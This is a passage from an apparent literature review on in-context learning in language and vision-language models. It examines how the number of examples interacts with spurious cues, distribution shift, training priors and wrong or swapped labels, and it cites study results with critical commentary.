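The longest prompts in this literature appear in work on small networks trained specifically for in-context learning. *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues, 2024) used transformers with 80 million parameters that read numerical descriptions of images instead of text. Its main task, Waterbirds, is to tell landbirds from waterbirds when most landbirds appear against land backgrounds and most waterbirds against water. Counterexamples, such as a waterbird on land, made up 10% of each class in the prompt.

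Their method has two parts:

1. They shuffle the dimensions of the image descriptions differently for every training prompt. This stops the network from memorising what a waterbird looks like, so it has to learn from the examples.
2. After each example, they insert a test image from a collection in which background and bird are unrelated, and they train the network only on its answers to those images. Following the background therefore costs accuracy at every prompt length.

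They compared the network with ordinary algorithms fitted afresh to the examples in each prompt. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the standard way to train a classifier. It looks for the classifier with the lowest average error, or loss, over all n examples. GroupDRO first divides the examples into groups, here the four combinations of bird and background, and minimises the loss of the group that is doing worst:

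ERM: minimise (1/n) × Σᵢ lossᵢ

GroupDRO: minimise the largest average loss of any group

If the label matches the background in 90% of the examples, a classifier can have a low average loss while getting nearly every counterexample wrong. GroupDRO penalises these errors directly, but it requires a background label for every example. A third method, nearest neighbour, copies the label of the most similar example.

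In the original images, the descriptions captured the bird much better than the background, so the background was only a weak cue. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore made a harder version by adding a strong background signal. The table shows accuracy on this version for the worst of the four groups.

| Number of examples | 4 | 16 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained to resist the cue | 61.9% | 75.9% | 81.9% | 88.4% | 90.2% |
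| Transformer with shuffling only | 10.9% | 46.2% | 58.4% | 74.3% | 77.5% |
| GroupDRO | 7.4% | 2.8% | 17.6% | 65.1% | 86.9% |
| ERM | 6.8% | 1.9% | 35.3% | 45.8% | 75.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | 5.4% | 3.5% | 27.9% | 52.6% | 71.2% |

The three ordinary algorithms got worse from 4 to 16 examples and then improved sharply at 32, probably because the shorter prompts had no counterexamples. A tenth of the examples in each class is 0.8 examples in a 16-example prompt and 1.6 in a 32-example prompt. If each example had instead been made a counterexample independently with 10% probability, 57% of the 16-example prompts would have included at least one in any given class, and accuracy of 2% or 3% would be hard to explain.

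Both transformers improved at the task over the same range without counterexamples in the prompt. Their training included many counterexamples, which could have led them to rely more on the bird than on the background.

That advantage was narrow. On the original Waterbirds images with 512 examples, the resistant transformer scored 92.0% on the worst group, compared with 88.5% for ERM, 91.1% for GroupDRO and 93.4% for nearest neighbour. On the version with the stronger background, the transformer trained on the original images got all the majority cases right and all the counterexamples wrong.

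Training on a wide variety of artificial tasks helped only partly. The best such network reached 92.2% on the original images with 256 examples. It scored 2.3% on the version with the strong background, although a 256-example prompt should have contained about 25 counterexamples. ERM reached 65.4% with the same number of examples.

### Cues that come from training

Examples can also counteract a bias that a model already has. Schoch and Ji fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 200 examples in which length predicted the label, then prompted it with 16 more. Randomly chosen examples essentially removed the length bias. Examples with the opposite link between length and label gave the model the opposite bias, so 16 examples in the prompt could outweigh 200 in the fine-tuning data.

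A prior learned from ordinary training data may be harder to shift than one learned from 200 examples. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* tests this with models that read both images and text. Its counterfactual images show animals with an altered number of legs, animals and traffic signs with the wrong colour or shape, and objects in unusual orientations or positions. A model that answers from what it expects will be wrong on these images, whereas the real images match expectations. The prompts had up to 32 examples, balanced across answers and, where possible, between real and counterfactual images.

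In the largest model, Qwen3-VL with 235 billion parameters, 16 examples raised accuracy by 27.2 percentage points on counterfactual images but only 2.9 on real ones. In the 32-billion-parameter version, accuracy rose by 15.1 points on counterfactual images and fell by 1.6 on real ones. If the examples had only taught the answer format, accuracy should have risen on both kinds of image. The changes for each task, in percentage points, were as follows.

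| Task | 8 billion, counterfactual | 32 billion, counterfactual | 235 billion, counterfactual | 32 billion, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of legs | +8.6 | +32.6 | +29.4 | −7.0 |
| Animal colour | +6.7 | +15.3 | +18.9 | −3.8 |
| Sign shape | +4.8 | +12.3 | +15.6 | 0.0 |
| Direction an object faces | −11.5 | +21.0 | +39.8 | −0.5 |
| Relative position | −3.4 | +5.2 | +12.3 | −0.2 |

Accuracy on real animals fell by 7 points after the model saw examples of animals with the wrong number of legs, which suggests some overcorrection. The large gains on direction are also hard to interpret, because every counterfactual image in that task had the answer "up" or "down" and no real image did. The examples may have helped partly by showing that these rare answers occur.

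In other model families, the results are weaker than the paper's summary implies. The paper reports that 16 examples raised accuracy over all images by 9.7 to 30.3 points in five models of about 30 billion parameters. But averaging its scores for the five tasks, weighted by the number of images, gives much smaller gains for three of those models: about 20 points instead of 30.3 for Qwen3.5, 3 instead of 18.3 for InternVL3.5, and 2 instead of 15.5 for Qwen2.5-VL. The same calculation roughly confirms the reported gains for Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4, at about 10 and 11 points.

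Small models often gained nothing or got worse. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 lost 41.8 points on direction with 16 examples. The larger Qwen3-VL models kept improving up to 32 examples, while Qwen3.5 and InternVL3.5 declined after about 8 to 16. The researchers suggest that prompt length may be the cause, since 16 or 32 examples with images can take up more than 100,000 tokens.

Examples can bring out a skill that a prior hides, but they did not make unreliable counting reliable. The gains in counting legs were smaller for animals with four or five legs. In a test with 8 to 16 plain shapes, which involve no expectation about animals, examples helped with some numbers and hurt with others.

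Other tests support the idea that a prior caused many of the errors. Without any examples, hiding the parts of the image that the model represented as, say, "peacock" raised the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL's accuracy at counting legs from 32.1% to 46.3%. Stating the prior in words ("Dogs typically have 4 legs") lowered accuracy without examples by about 4 points, but 16 examples added 22.1 points, about as much as they did without the statement.

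### Do extra examples help only if they include counterexamples?

The earlier Bayesian calculation suggests that whether extra examples help should depend on the counterexamples in the prompt. No study described here tests this directly by fixing the number of examples in a language model's prompt and varying the share that are counterexamples. However, the studies that vary the number of examples can be compared by what their prompts contained.

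| Cue and learner | Number of examples | Counterexamples in the prompt | Reliance on the cue as k grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted sentence, OPT models | 2 to 8 | None | Mostly falls |
| Length, Llama-3-8B and GPT-Neo | 2 to 32 | None | Grows from about 8 examples |
| Strong background, ERM and GroupDRO | 4 to 512 | Probably none up to 16, then 10% | Grows up to 16, then falls overall |
| Strong background, transformer trained to resist it | 4 to 512 | Probably none up to 16, then 10% | Falls throughout |
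| Strong background, transformer trained on other tasks | 4 to 256 | Probably none up to 16, then 10% | Stays very high |
| Expectations from training, large Qwen3-VL models | 0 to 32 | About half, where possible | Falls |

The hindsight neglect task and the main experiments on planted triggers each used a fixed number of examples, so they show that a model can follow a spurious cue but not how the number of examples affects this.

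The results for text length and for ordinary algorithms fit the hypothesis best. Schoch and Ji also tested the same numbers of randomly chosen examples, in which long and short texts occur with both labels. With these examples, test accuracy differed less between short and long texts than with the biased examples. This is the closest to a direct comparison in a language model, although the random examples also had less extreme lengths.

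The strict form of the hypothesis is probably wrong, however. The planted sentence lost influence between two and eight examples without any counterexamples, and the resistant transformer improved before any were likely to have appeared. In both cases, the model may have already learned roughly what the real task was, from ordinary text or special training. Extra examples could then help it perform that task without showing that the cue was unreliable.

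Counterexamples are not always enough either, because the learner must also be able to use them. About 25 of them made almost no difference to the transformer trained on other tasks, even though ordinary algorithms could learn from the same prompts. The Bayesian calculation assumes that the learner already has the right rule among its candidates and gives each example its full weight.

The results on images and text are harder to interpret because no prompt in that study contained only real images. Its closest control, examples of counting plain shapes, raised accuracy at counting animal legs from 32.1% to 43.5%. The usual mix of real and altered animals raised it to 54.4%, about twice the gain. Plain shapes don't contradict any expectation about animals, so they seem to help by making clear that the task is to count what is visible. The other half of the gain may come from the altered animals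 or from examples that look more like the test images. Comparing prompts of 16 real animals with prompts of 8 real and 8 altered ones would show how much the altered animals contribute.

### Removing the cue

The simplest remedy is to choose examples in which the cue and the label are unrelated. Schoch and Ji found that random selection was enough when the dataset itself was balanced. If the cue correlates with the label throughout the dataset, random selection reproduces that correlation, and the prompt writer has to look for counterexamples deliberately. Reversing the cue in every example only replaces one shortcut with another, as their opposite-length prompts show.

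Balancing the examples requires knowing what the cue is. Tang and colleagues suggest looking for it by hiding one word of the prompt at a time and measuring how much the model's answer changes. In their tests, the planted words stood out. A cue such as length or writing style would be harder to find this way, because it doesn't belong to any single word.

Picking the examples that give the highest accuracy does not solve the problem, because a cue produces correct answers on ordinary test cases. Tang and colleagues found that triggers did as much damage in their best prompts as in their worse ones. In *The Silent Amplifier*, Guo, Gao and colleagues tested for social bias by having models name the emotion in sentences about men and women. Some sets of examples that gave high accuracy also produced large differences between men and women.

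In their most striking case, a 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model recognised sadness in 88% of the sad sentences about women and 42% of those about men. Without examples, the figures were 52% and 68%. But they picked this model because its bias varied most between sets of examples, and their broader claim that examples amplify bias compares the worst results from several random draws. The result shows that an unlucky set of examples can create a gap, but not that examples usually do. They did not present it as a test of how the number of examples affects bias.

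Guo and colleagues' remedy, ReBE, places a few trained vectors in front of the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Training adjusts these vectors to keep the labels correct while weakening the link between the emotion and the person's gender or race. They report that this lowers the largest biases without much loss of accuracy and works with several ways of choosing examples. ReBE does not require finding counterexamples for each prompt, but it needs training data that records the gender or race in each sentence, so someone must still identify the cue in advance.

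Another approach is to train a model to give the same answer with and without a cue. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested four versions of this on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The training used one type of cue, a suggested answer such as "I believe the answer is B", and all four versions made the models follow that cue less. The effect was weaker on five other types of cue, two of which were misleading sets of examples.

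The training also reduced the influence of correct hints about as much as that of wrong ones, even on questions that the models could not answer alone. This is a serious drawback for in-context learning, where examples are meant to influence the answer. A model that gave less weight to everything in the prompt would resist misleading examples, but it would also learn less from the counterexamples that could correct it.

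## Do more examples help when test cases differ from the examples?

Adding examples usually raises accuracy on test cases that differ from the examples, but there is little evidence that it narrows the accuracy gap between those cases and ones that resemble the examples. De Wynter ran the largest experiment on this question, using only artificial data to control how the test cases differed from the examples. He collected 1.89 million answers from each of GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE.

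The nine tasks are puzzles with exact answers, such as checking a route through a maze or tracking the balance in a vending machine. All but one are yes-or-no questions. The inputs are mostly strings of arbitrary symbols, so a model can rely on little besides the prompt. Prompts had 0, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 examples. Because 5% of the labels were deliberately wrong, a model that had learned the true rule would score 95%.

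### How to shift a string of zeros and ones

In the parity task, the model reads a string of 0s and 1s and answers 1 if the number of 0s is even and 0 if it is odd. The string 0000110010010010000000 has 17 zeros, so the answer is 0. A small random generator writes each string one character at a time, either repeating the last character or switching to the other one, until it stops.

The examples come from a generator with one set of probabilities, and the shifted test strings come from generators with other probabilities. The size of the shift, δ, is the largest difference between the two sets, and was 0, 0.2, 0.45, 0.65 or 0.85. If the examples' generator switched digits 10% of the time, a test generator with a shift of 0.65 could switch 75% of the time. The examples would then tend to look like 0000011110 and the test strings like 0101101010, but the rule for labelling them would be the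 same.

Parity strings average 17 or 18 characters at every level of shift, but in several other tasks shifted inputs are longer than unshifted ones. In a task that involves deciding whether a string contains "abcabb", the average length grows from 40 characters with no shift to 179 at the largest shift. In another, which involves deciding whether the second half of a string is the first half reversed, it grows from 86 characters to 567. Long strings are harder to check whatever the examples look like, so the shift gap on these tasks partly reflects the difficulty of longer strings. Shift lowered accuracy most on the reversal task, where the strings also grew most.

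### Accuracy by number of examples and by shift

The table gives the average slopes for five types of prompt. It also gives average accuracy, first with answers in the wrong format counted as errors and then with those answers left out.

| Prompt | Points gained per step in number of examples | Points lost per step in shift | Accuracy, format errors counted | Accuracy, format errors left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
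| Examples alone | 8.3 | 0.4 | 43% | 53% |
| Examples and a task description | 4.4 | 0.5 | 53% | 56% |
| The same, plus the generator's code | 4.5 | 0.5 | 53% | 58% |
| Examples and an automatically tuned description | 5.4 | 0.5 | 52% | 57% |
| Examples with step-by-step solutions | 3.3 | 1.4 | 46% | 56% |

A step here must mean a move from one tested value to the next, because a gain of 8.3 points per example would exceed 100% after about a dozen examples. With examples alone, accuracy therefore rose by about 41 points between 2 and 100 examples, and fell by only 1.6 points between no shift and the largest shift. With step-by-step solutions, accuracy rose less than half as much and fell by 5.6 points. All four models lost the most accuracy to shift when given step-by-step solutions, with GPT-4o losing about 11 points.

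In seven of the nine tasks, average performance across the models was highest with 50 or 100 examples. In four of those seven, it was highest with 100, the largest number tested, so the true peak may be beyond 100. Performance on other tasks peaks much earlier. *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025) tested two Gemini 2.0 models, one with a reasoning stage, on algebra problems that differed from the examples. Accuracy levelled off at about 10 examples and in most cases declined beyond 50.

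### Wrong answers and unreadable ones

A badly formatted answer counted as an error, so part of the gain from extra examples came from learning the answer format. With two examples and no instructions, the models averaged 9% on one of the maze tasks, where always answering "yes" would have scored about 50%, so most of their answers must have been badly formatted. When de Wynter excluded such answers, the average gain per step fell from 5.4 points to 4.7. Format therefore accounts for about an eighth of the average gain, and the rest comes from better answers.

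Format matters more for the finding about step-by-step solutions. Leaving out unreadable answers makes these solutions' sensitivity to shift hard to see, which de Wynter takes as a reason to keep counting unreadable answers. But many of those answers may have hit the 1,024-token output limit. The worked solutions for the "abcabb" task use about 20 tokens per character of the string, so the limit allows about 50 characters. An average unshifted string fits, but an average string at the largest shift would need some 3,600 tokens. With five step-by-step examples, the models averaged 24% on this task, although another type of prompt reached 94%.

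This explanation wouldn't apply to parity, where the strings stay short. A user with the same limit would see the same failures. But a higher limit might remove much of the apparent fragility, so the slope of 1.4 points is weak evidence that step-by-step examples teach a model a rule that works only on familiar inputs.

### Changing the order, labels and instructions

The main tests used the same examples in the same order for every question. Shuffling them made little difference to average accuracy. On the reversal task, for example, the best average was 64% with shuffling and 61% without. With step-by-step solutions, the loss from shift stayed at 1.4 points per step.

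In a test run only on GPT-4o, de Wynter drew new examples for every question instead of reusing a fixed set, and average accuracy fell from 48% to 43%. On the eight yes-or-no tasks, it fell from 47% to 29% when the prompt contained examples alone. De Wynter interprets this as a sign that a model learns the particular examples it sees and fails to generalise. But a model keeps no memory from one question to the next, so it cannot benefit from seeing the same examples again. A fixed set can do better only if it is better than most sets, perhaps because its labels are balanced. The drop is therefore better evidence that accuracy depends on which examples are chosen than that the model generalises poorly.

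In another test, all the examples had the same label. (The paper describes them as all negative in one place and all positive in another.) GPT-4o did about as well as it did with ordinary examples, scoring 63% with a task description and 48% with examples alone. The 63% is not surprising, because the description states the rule. The 48% is close to what a model would score by always giving the same answer, so it is little evidence that a model can learn the task from examples with only one label.

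The last major test replaced the instructions with random words. Accuracy started very low but rose faster as examples were added than with any other type of prompt. The table compares the best average accuracy for random-word prompts with the best for any ordinary prompt.

| Task | Best ordinary prompt | Best with nonsense instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 80% | 80% |
| Finding "abcabb" | 94% | 92% |
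| Vending machine, checking a balance | 81% | 78% |
| Maze, completing a route | 77% | 74% |
| Maze, checking a full route | 63% | 54% |
| Reversal | 61% | 51% |
| Following stack operations | 73% | 56% |
| Checking that a path visits every point of a graph once | 89% | 68% |

The claim that instructions stop mattering with enough examples holds for the first four tasks, but in the other four, real instructions or worked solutions still added 9 to 21 points. Replacing the reasoning in the examples with random words lowered accuracy far more, to an average of about 23%. Even then, with 100 examples, GPT-4o reached 63% on the parity task.

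De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a real but fragile form of learning that relies on statistical regularities in the prompt. The uneven results across tasks are better evidence of fragility than the shift slopes, most of which are small. The conclusion may also be out of date. The four models date from 2023 and 2024, and de Wynter excluded reasoning models because users could not control their step-by-step reasoning. De Wynter predicts that reasoning models would do better but remain sensitive to shift.

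### Does the gap change with the number of examples?

De Wynter's tables show that extra examples helped on shifted cases. Average accuracy with examples alone rose by about 41 points. That average covers five test sets, four of them shifted, so even a rise from 0% to 100% on the unshifted set would have lifted it by only 20 points. The tables don't show how much extra examples helped at each level of shift, because they average the effect of examples over all levels of shift and the effect of shift over all numbers of examples. The paper does plot accuracy for each number of examples at each level of shift.

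An older study, *On Robustness of Prompt-based Semantic Parsing with Large Pre-trained Language Model* (Zhuo, Li and colleagues, 2023), reports the gap for each number of examples. The researchers tested how well Codex, a model that OpenAI trained on code and has since discontinued, turned questions about US geography into database queries. They altered each test question in seven ways meant to preserve its meaning, such as adding typos, swapping words or paraphrasing the whole sentence, but left the examples in the prompt unchanged.

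| Number of examples | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original questions | 57.1% | 66.5% | 74.4% | 79.7% | 81.9% | 84.6% |
| Average accuracy on altered questions | 41.4% | 53.4% | 56.8% | 60.4% | 62.6% | 66.6% |
| Gap (points) | 15.7 | 13.1 | 17.6 | 19.2 | 19.3 | 18.0 |

Codex got better at both kinds of question, but the average gap widened from 5 to 20 examples and then stayed about the same. Between 5 and 50 examples, the gap shrank from 3.3 points to 2.2 for typos but grew from 22.0 to 27.4 for paraphrases. One possible reason is that extra examples taught Codex to recognise common ways of phrasing a question, which is less useful once someone has rephrased it.

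Zhuo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that more examples improve robustness. They rely on another measure, the share of correctly answered questions that Codex still answers correctly after the alteration, which they report rose from 75.7% with 5 examples to 83.2% with 50. These shares are inconsistent with their accuracy results. With 50 examples, Codex answered 84.6% of the original questions correctly. If it still answered 83.2% of those correctly after the alteration, its accuracy on the altered questions would be at least 70.4%, but it was only 66.6%. Based on the accuracies in the table, the share was at most 80.3% with 5 examples and 78.7% with 50, so it may not have risen.

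There is also some doubt about whether the gap widens with more examples. In a separate run with 50 random examples, accuracy on the original questions was lower, at 74.2%, but accuracy on the altered questions matched the other run to two decimal places. Two independent runs are unlikely to agree so exactly, so one of the figures may be a mistake. If 74.2% is correct, the gap with 50 examples was 7.6 points, smaller than with 5.

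A second dataset, with questions about academic papers, also gives some support for the gap widening as examples are added at low shot counts. The gap was 6.6 points with three examples, 6.8 with five and 15.0 with ten. The ten-example figure has a similar discrepancy, but the alternative result would still give a gap of 11.6 points.

Including altered questions among the examples did little to help. Adding them to a prompt with ten ordinary examples left accuracy on the original geography questions between 73.6% and 75.5%. Doubling the number of ordinary examples instead raised accuracy to 79.7%, and it improved the share of answers that held up when the questions were altered by at least as much as adding altered examples did. Choosing varied examples helped more. With 50 examples chosen to cover different kinds of wording, Codex answered 77.7% of the altered questions correctly, 11 points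 more than with random examples. That gain is almost as large as the one from increasing the number of random examples from 5 to 50.

### Examples that fit two rules of grammar

Extra examples cannot show a model which of two rules to follow if they all fit both, as with the countries whose capital is also their largest city. Mueller, Webson and colleagues built such a case from English grammar in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023). The model had to turn a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. For example, "The yaks near my salamanders have amused your unicorn" becomes "Have the yaks near my salamanders amused your unicorn?"

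Moving the main auxiliary and moving the first auxiliary give the same result here. They give different results for "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks", where the first auxiliary is "have" but the main one is "haven't". The prompts contained only sentences where the two results match, and the shifted test cases contained only sentences where they differ.

Most of the ten models did well on familiar sentences, but their accuracy on shifted ones varied widely. Model size explained little of this variation. Models trained on more code tended to do better, which suggests that the rule a model followed depended more on its prior than on its prompt. Nearly all the prompts had eight examples, and a few long ones had four, so the experiment shows a gap in accuracy between familiar and shifted sentences but doesn't measure how that gap depends on k.

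In most of their mistakes, however, the models moved whichever auxiliary was not negative, so they would choose "have" over "haven't" regardless of position. The examples contradicted this rule, because half of their verbs were negative. More examples could in principle correct this error, since each negative example is evidence against the rule.

A second test used examples from MNLI, a general collection of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and test cases from HANS, where the two sentences share most of their words even when one doesn't follow from the other. For example, "The lawyer advised the actor" does not follow from "The lawyer was advised by the actor". GPT-4 scored 97% when one sentence followed from the other and 64% when it didn't.

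Adding worked reasoning to the examples lowered accuracy on the "no" cases for eight of the ten models. Accuracy fell from 81% to 59% for code-davinci-002, the version of Codex that Zhuo and colleagues used, and from 68% to 51% for Llama 2. Both models became more accurate on the "yes" cases, so the reasoning seems to have made them more likely to say yes. This is better evidence than de Wynter's that worked reasoning can make a model more fragile under shift, because the sentences are short and an output limit is unlikely to explain the drop. GPT-3.5 Turbo may be an exception. Its accuracy fell to about 9% on both kinds of case, which suggests it often gave neither answer.

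### How close is the nearest example?

Distribution shift can also vary from one test case to the next. A prompt for translating legal text may contain a near-copy of one test sentence but nothing like another. Extra examples can therefore help by making a close match more likely, provided the model uses related examples.

Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) found in *Contrast Matters* that whether more examples help when test cases differ from them depends on the model's training. They fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on tasks such as translation and writing database queries, with up to five examples in each training prompt. They compared three ways of choosing these examples, then tested the models with five examples that ranged from unrelated to almost identical to the test case.

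| Examples during fine-tuning | Test case with no close example | Test case with a very close example |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Good | Little benefit, often worse than after fine-tuning without examples |
| The most similar ones available | Usually weaker | Good |
| A mixture | Good | Good |

The mixture included prompts with random examples, prompts with similar examples, and prompts with one similar example among random ones. Some prompts also contained a paraphrase of the training case and its correct answer.

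Malu and colleagues tracked what the models relied on during training to find out why the results differed. A model trained only with random examples gradually stopped using them, since they rarely helped, and came to depend on its weights. A model trained only with similar examples learned less of the task itself and became more likely to copy. When the researchers swapped answers between the examples in a prompt, so that every example had the wrong answer, this model was more likely than the others to reproduce an answer from an unrelated example.

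None of these tests used more than five examples. Malu and colleagues leave long prompts as an open question, and note that such prompts would naturally contain examples with varying degrees of similarity to the test case. If their explanation holds for long prompts, a model that has learned to ignore its examples would gain little from a hundred of them, even if one was nearly identical to the test case.

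### What linear regression predicts

Mathematical theory mostly studies a simpler problem, linear regression. Each example is a list of d numbers, x, and its answer is a weighted sum of those numbers plus some random noise. The learner has to work out the weights. The standard method, least squares, picks the weights that fit the examples best. If the examples' inputs follow a standard bell curve in every dimension, its average squared error on a new input, beyond the unavoidable noise, is

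extra error = σ² × |x|² / (k − d − 1)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise and |x|² is the average squared length of the test inputs. The formula holds only when k is larger than d + 1. Moving the test inputs away from the examples increases |x|², so the same error in the weights produces a larger prediction error. The table shows the extra error for d = 10 and σ² = 1, when the examples stay centred on 0 in every dimension but the test inputs move.

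| Test inputs centred on | k = 21 | k = 111 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no shift) | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 17.0 | 1.7 |

In this ideal case, adding 90 examples cuts every error to a tenth. The absolute gap between the first and last rows shrinks from 16 to 1.6, although the shifted cases still have 17 times the error of the familiar ones.

This result assumes that the same linear rule holds everywhere. If the true rule is instead y = x² and the examples all have x between 0 and 1, the best-fitting line is y = x − 1/6. That line works tolerably within that range, but at x = 2 it predicts 1.83 when the right answer is 4. More examples from the same range only narrow the learner's estimate around this wrong line.

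Transformers do not always behave like least squares, even on linear problems. In *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023) trained small transformers on prompts with ten-dimensional inputs centred on 0, then tested them on prompts where the inputs of both the examples and the test case were centred on 2 or 4. Accuracy degraded gradually at 2, but at 4 the transformers no longer learned from their examples. Least squares would still have worked, because ten independent examples without noise determine the ten weights exactly, wherever the inputs are centred. Performance on prompts like those in training also did not predict which networks would do best on shifted prompts.

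In that experiment the examples match the test case but differ from the training data, which is a separate kind of shift. Most of the theory concerns this kind. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), for instance, trains transformers on one part of a space of tasks and tests them on tasks from outside it. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, derive an upper limit on the error for a transformer with a single layer and a simplified, linear form of attention:

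worst-case error ≤ ordinary error + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N + a term of order 1/N

N is the number of examples, ρ is the size of the shift in the task distribution, m measures the network's capacity, and C₁ and C₂ do not depend on any of these. Ordinary error, the error without a shift, falls as N grows. The term with ρ² also falls, but slowly, since halving it takes four times as many examples. Adding examples has no effect on the term with √(d/m), which shrinks only if the network has more capacity. According to this limit, extra examples can offset part of the harm from a shift but not all of it.

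Zhang and colleagues also state that the number of extra examples needed to make up for a shift grows at least in proportion to ρ². In their simulations, making up for a shift of ρ = 1 took about 1,200 extra examples for the smallest network and 675 for the largest. The limit itself implies faster growth, because N has to grow with ρ⁴ to keep ρ²/√N constant. A shift twice as large would therefore need 16 times as many examples.

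They contrast their approach with 2025 work by Ma and colleagues, which restricts how much more probable the shift can make any task. Under that restriction, it studies the best rate at which error can fall as data increases. Ma and colleagues' approach suits moderate changes in how often familiar tasks occur, while the 2026 limit also allows tasks to move to places where the training data had none.

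These results are only a rough guide to how language models behave. The proof in *Bigger Is Safer* relies on linear attention, which makes the network equivalent to a form of regression, and Zhang and colleagues identify this as the step most likely to fail for ordinary transformers. They also tested 21 pretrained language models, but they flipped labels in the prompt instead of shifting the tasks, so that experiment provides little evidence about the term with N. Regression also doesn't have the formatting errors and output limits that affected de Wynter's results.

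*Criterion-Conditional In-Context Learning* (2026) varies the number of examples when a prompt departs from a real model's habits. It gives vision-language models examples labelled by one of two criteria, so the same image can need a different answer under each. The tasks cover industrial inspection, medical diagnosis and video surveillance. Going from three examples to six or nine had small and unstable effects on whether the models adapted to the criterion, and they mostly kept to one fixed standard. Nine examples may be too few, since the Bayesian account predicts little change until the evidence outweighs the prior.

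## What happens when examples are mislabelled or unbalanced?

Wrong labels tend to do more harm in longer prompts if they make up a large enough share of the examples. However, an influential early study, *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), seemed to show that labels hardly matter. Min, Lyu and colleagues gave language models prompts of 16 examples with randomly chosen labels, and accuracy fell only slightly. They concluded that examples help mainly by showing a model which labels exist, what the texts look like and how to format an answer, and that the model doesn't learn from them which text gets which label.

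### Random labels

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the test on nine classification tasks with Llama, Llama-2 and Falcon models. They measured performance at every number of examples from zero to the most that fit in the context window. This took little compute because the model predicts each label in a prompt from the text before it, so one pass gives a result for every number of examples.

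They also looked at the probability of the right label, because it can change without affecting accuracy. A model that gives the right label a probability of 95% after correctly labelled examples and 60% after randomly labelled ones is right both times. For Llama-2-70B, at the longest prompts, random labels lowered the average log-probability of the right label by 0.51 on film reviews and 0.80 on news stories. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right label was 40% lower on film reviews and 55% lower on news stories. On MRPC, where the model judges whether two sentences mean the same, the average log-probability fell by only 0.04.

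The damage grew with the number of examples, and Min's team used at most 16. Kossen and colleagues give this as one of four reasons for the earlier result. The others are that Min's team measured only accuracy, tested only one model with more than 20 billion parameters, and included some tasks on which the models may have been close to guessing even with correct labels, so that wrong labels could lower accuracy only slightly.

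The Bayesian account suggests why 16 examples might be too few. In a two-way task, about half of all random labels are correct by chance, which supports a third rule, that the labels have nothing to do with the text, over both the normal rule and the reversed one. Suppose a learner starts with odds of 100 to 1 for the normal rule, sorting by sentiment, over this third rule, and expects 20% of labels to be wrong under the normal rule. A correct label multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and a wrong one by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. After 16 examples, half of them wrong, sentiment is still ahead by 2.8 to 1. After 32, again half wrong, the third rule is ahead by nearly 13 to 1.

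### Swapped labels

A harder test of whether a model learns from the labels is to swap them, so that every positive review is called negative and vice versa. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* swaps a growing share of the labels on six tasks, in prompts with 16 examples per class. It scores answers against the true labels, so accuracy far below 50% means the model is following the swapped ones.

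The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with no labels swapped to 22.5% with all of them swapped. Accuracy fell as low as 31% for Google's PaLM models but changed little for smaller models. Neither the original GPT-3 models nor Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM with extra training on following instructions, ever did clearly worse than guessing. The paper concludes that only large models can override what they learned in training.

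Kossen and colleagues dispute the claim about small models. In their tests, which used prompts up to the maximum length that would fit, models with 7 billion parameters also learned swapped labels to some extent. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that more examples helped every model tested to learn swapped labels, including some with little more than a billion parameters. The gain was largest for models built on attention and smaller for Mamba models, which use a running summary of the text instead of attention.

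Part of the disagreement may therefore be about how many examples a small model needs. But when the labels were meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", extra examples raised accuracy more for large models than for small ones. The instruction-trained 8-billion-parameter PaLM beat the ordinary version by 9.6 points on these labels, although instruction training had made PaLM worse at following swapped labels. So instruction training can make a model better at learning new labels and also more reliant on the usual meanings of familiar ones.

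Kossen and colleagues also asked models which of two researchers on their team had written a private message, a task that no model could have seen in training. Nearly all the models did better than chance, and accuracy rose with the number of examples. This is strong evidence that examples do more than remind a model of tasks it already knows.

But the models' uncertainty levelled off at a higher value for swapped labels than for normal ones, and a gap remained at the longest prompts. Telling the models that the labels were swapped helped only at first. The researchers conclude that examples cannot fully overcome a preference learned in training, which conflicts with the Bayesian prediction that enough evidence outweighs any prior.

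Discounting of older examples, as in the coin-flip test, could explain the gap. With a discount of 5% per example, a prompt of any length counts for no more than 20 full-weight examples. At 0.2 of log-odds each, these add up to at most 4. If the prior is worth 2 and doesn't fade, normal labels level off at log-odds of 6 (a probability of 99.8%) and swapped labels at 2 (88%), so adding more examples can't close the gap.

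Another of their experiments supports this idea. Some prompts switched from normal labels to swapped ones halfway, some did the reverse, and others alternated. Each prompt contained equal numbers of both, but the models favoured whichever kind came last. However, the curves stop where the context window ended, and what looks like a plateau may be a slow rise. The power law that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to a newer model, on a task with swapped label names, allows for such a rise.

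### How many examples outweigh a prior?

He, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Effect of Examples on In-Context Learning*, worked out an exact answer for a simplified case. Each text is a point in space, and the points of each class form a bell-shaped cloud around a centre. The learner knows from training roughly where the two centres tend to be, and uses the examples to work out where they are in this prompt. For the positive class, its best estimate is

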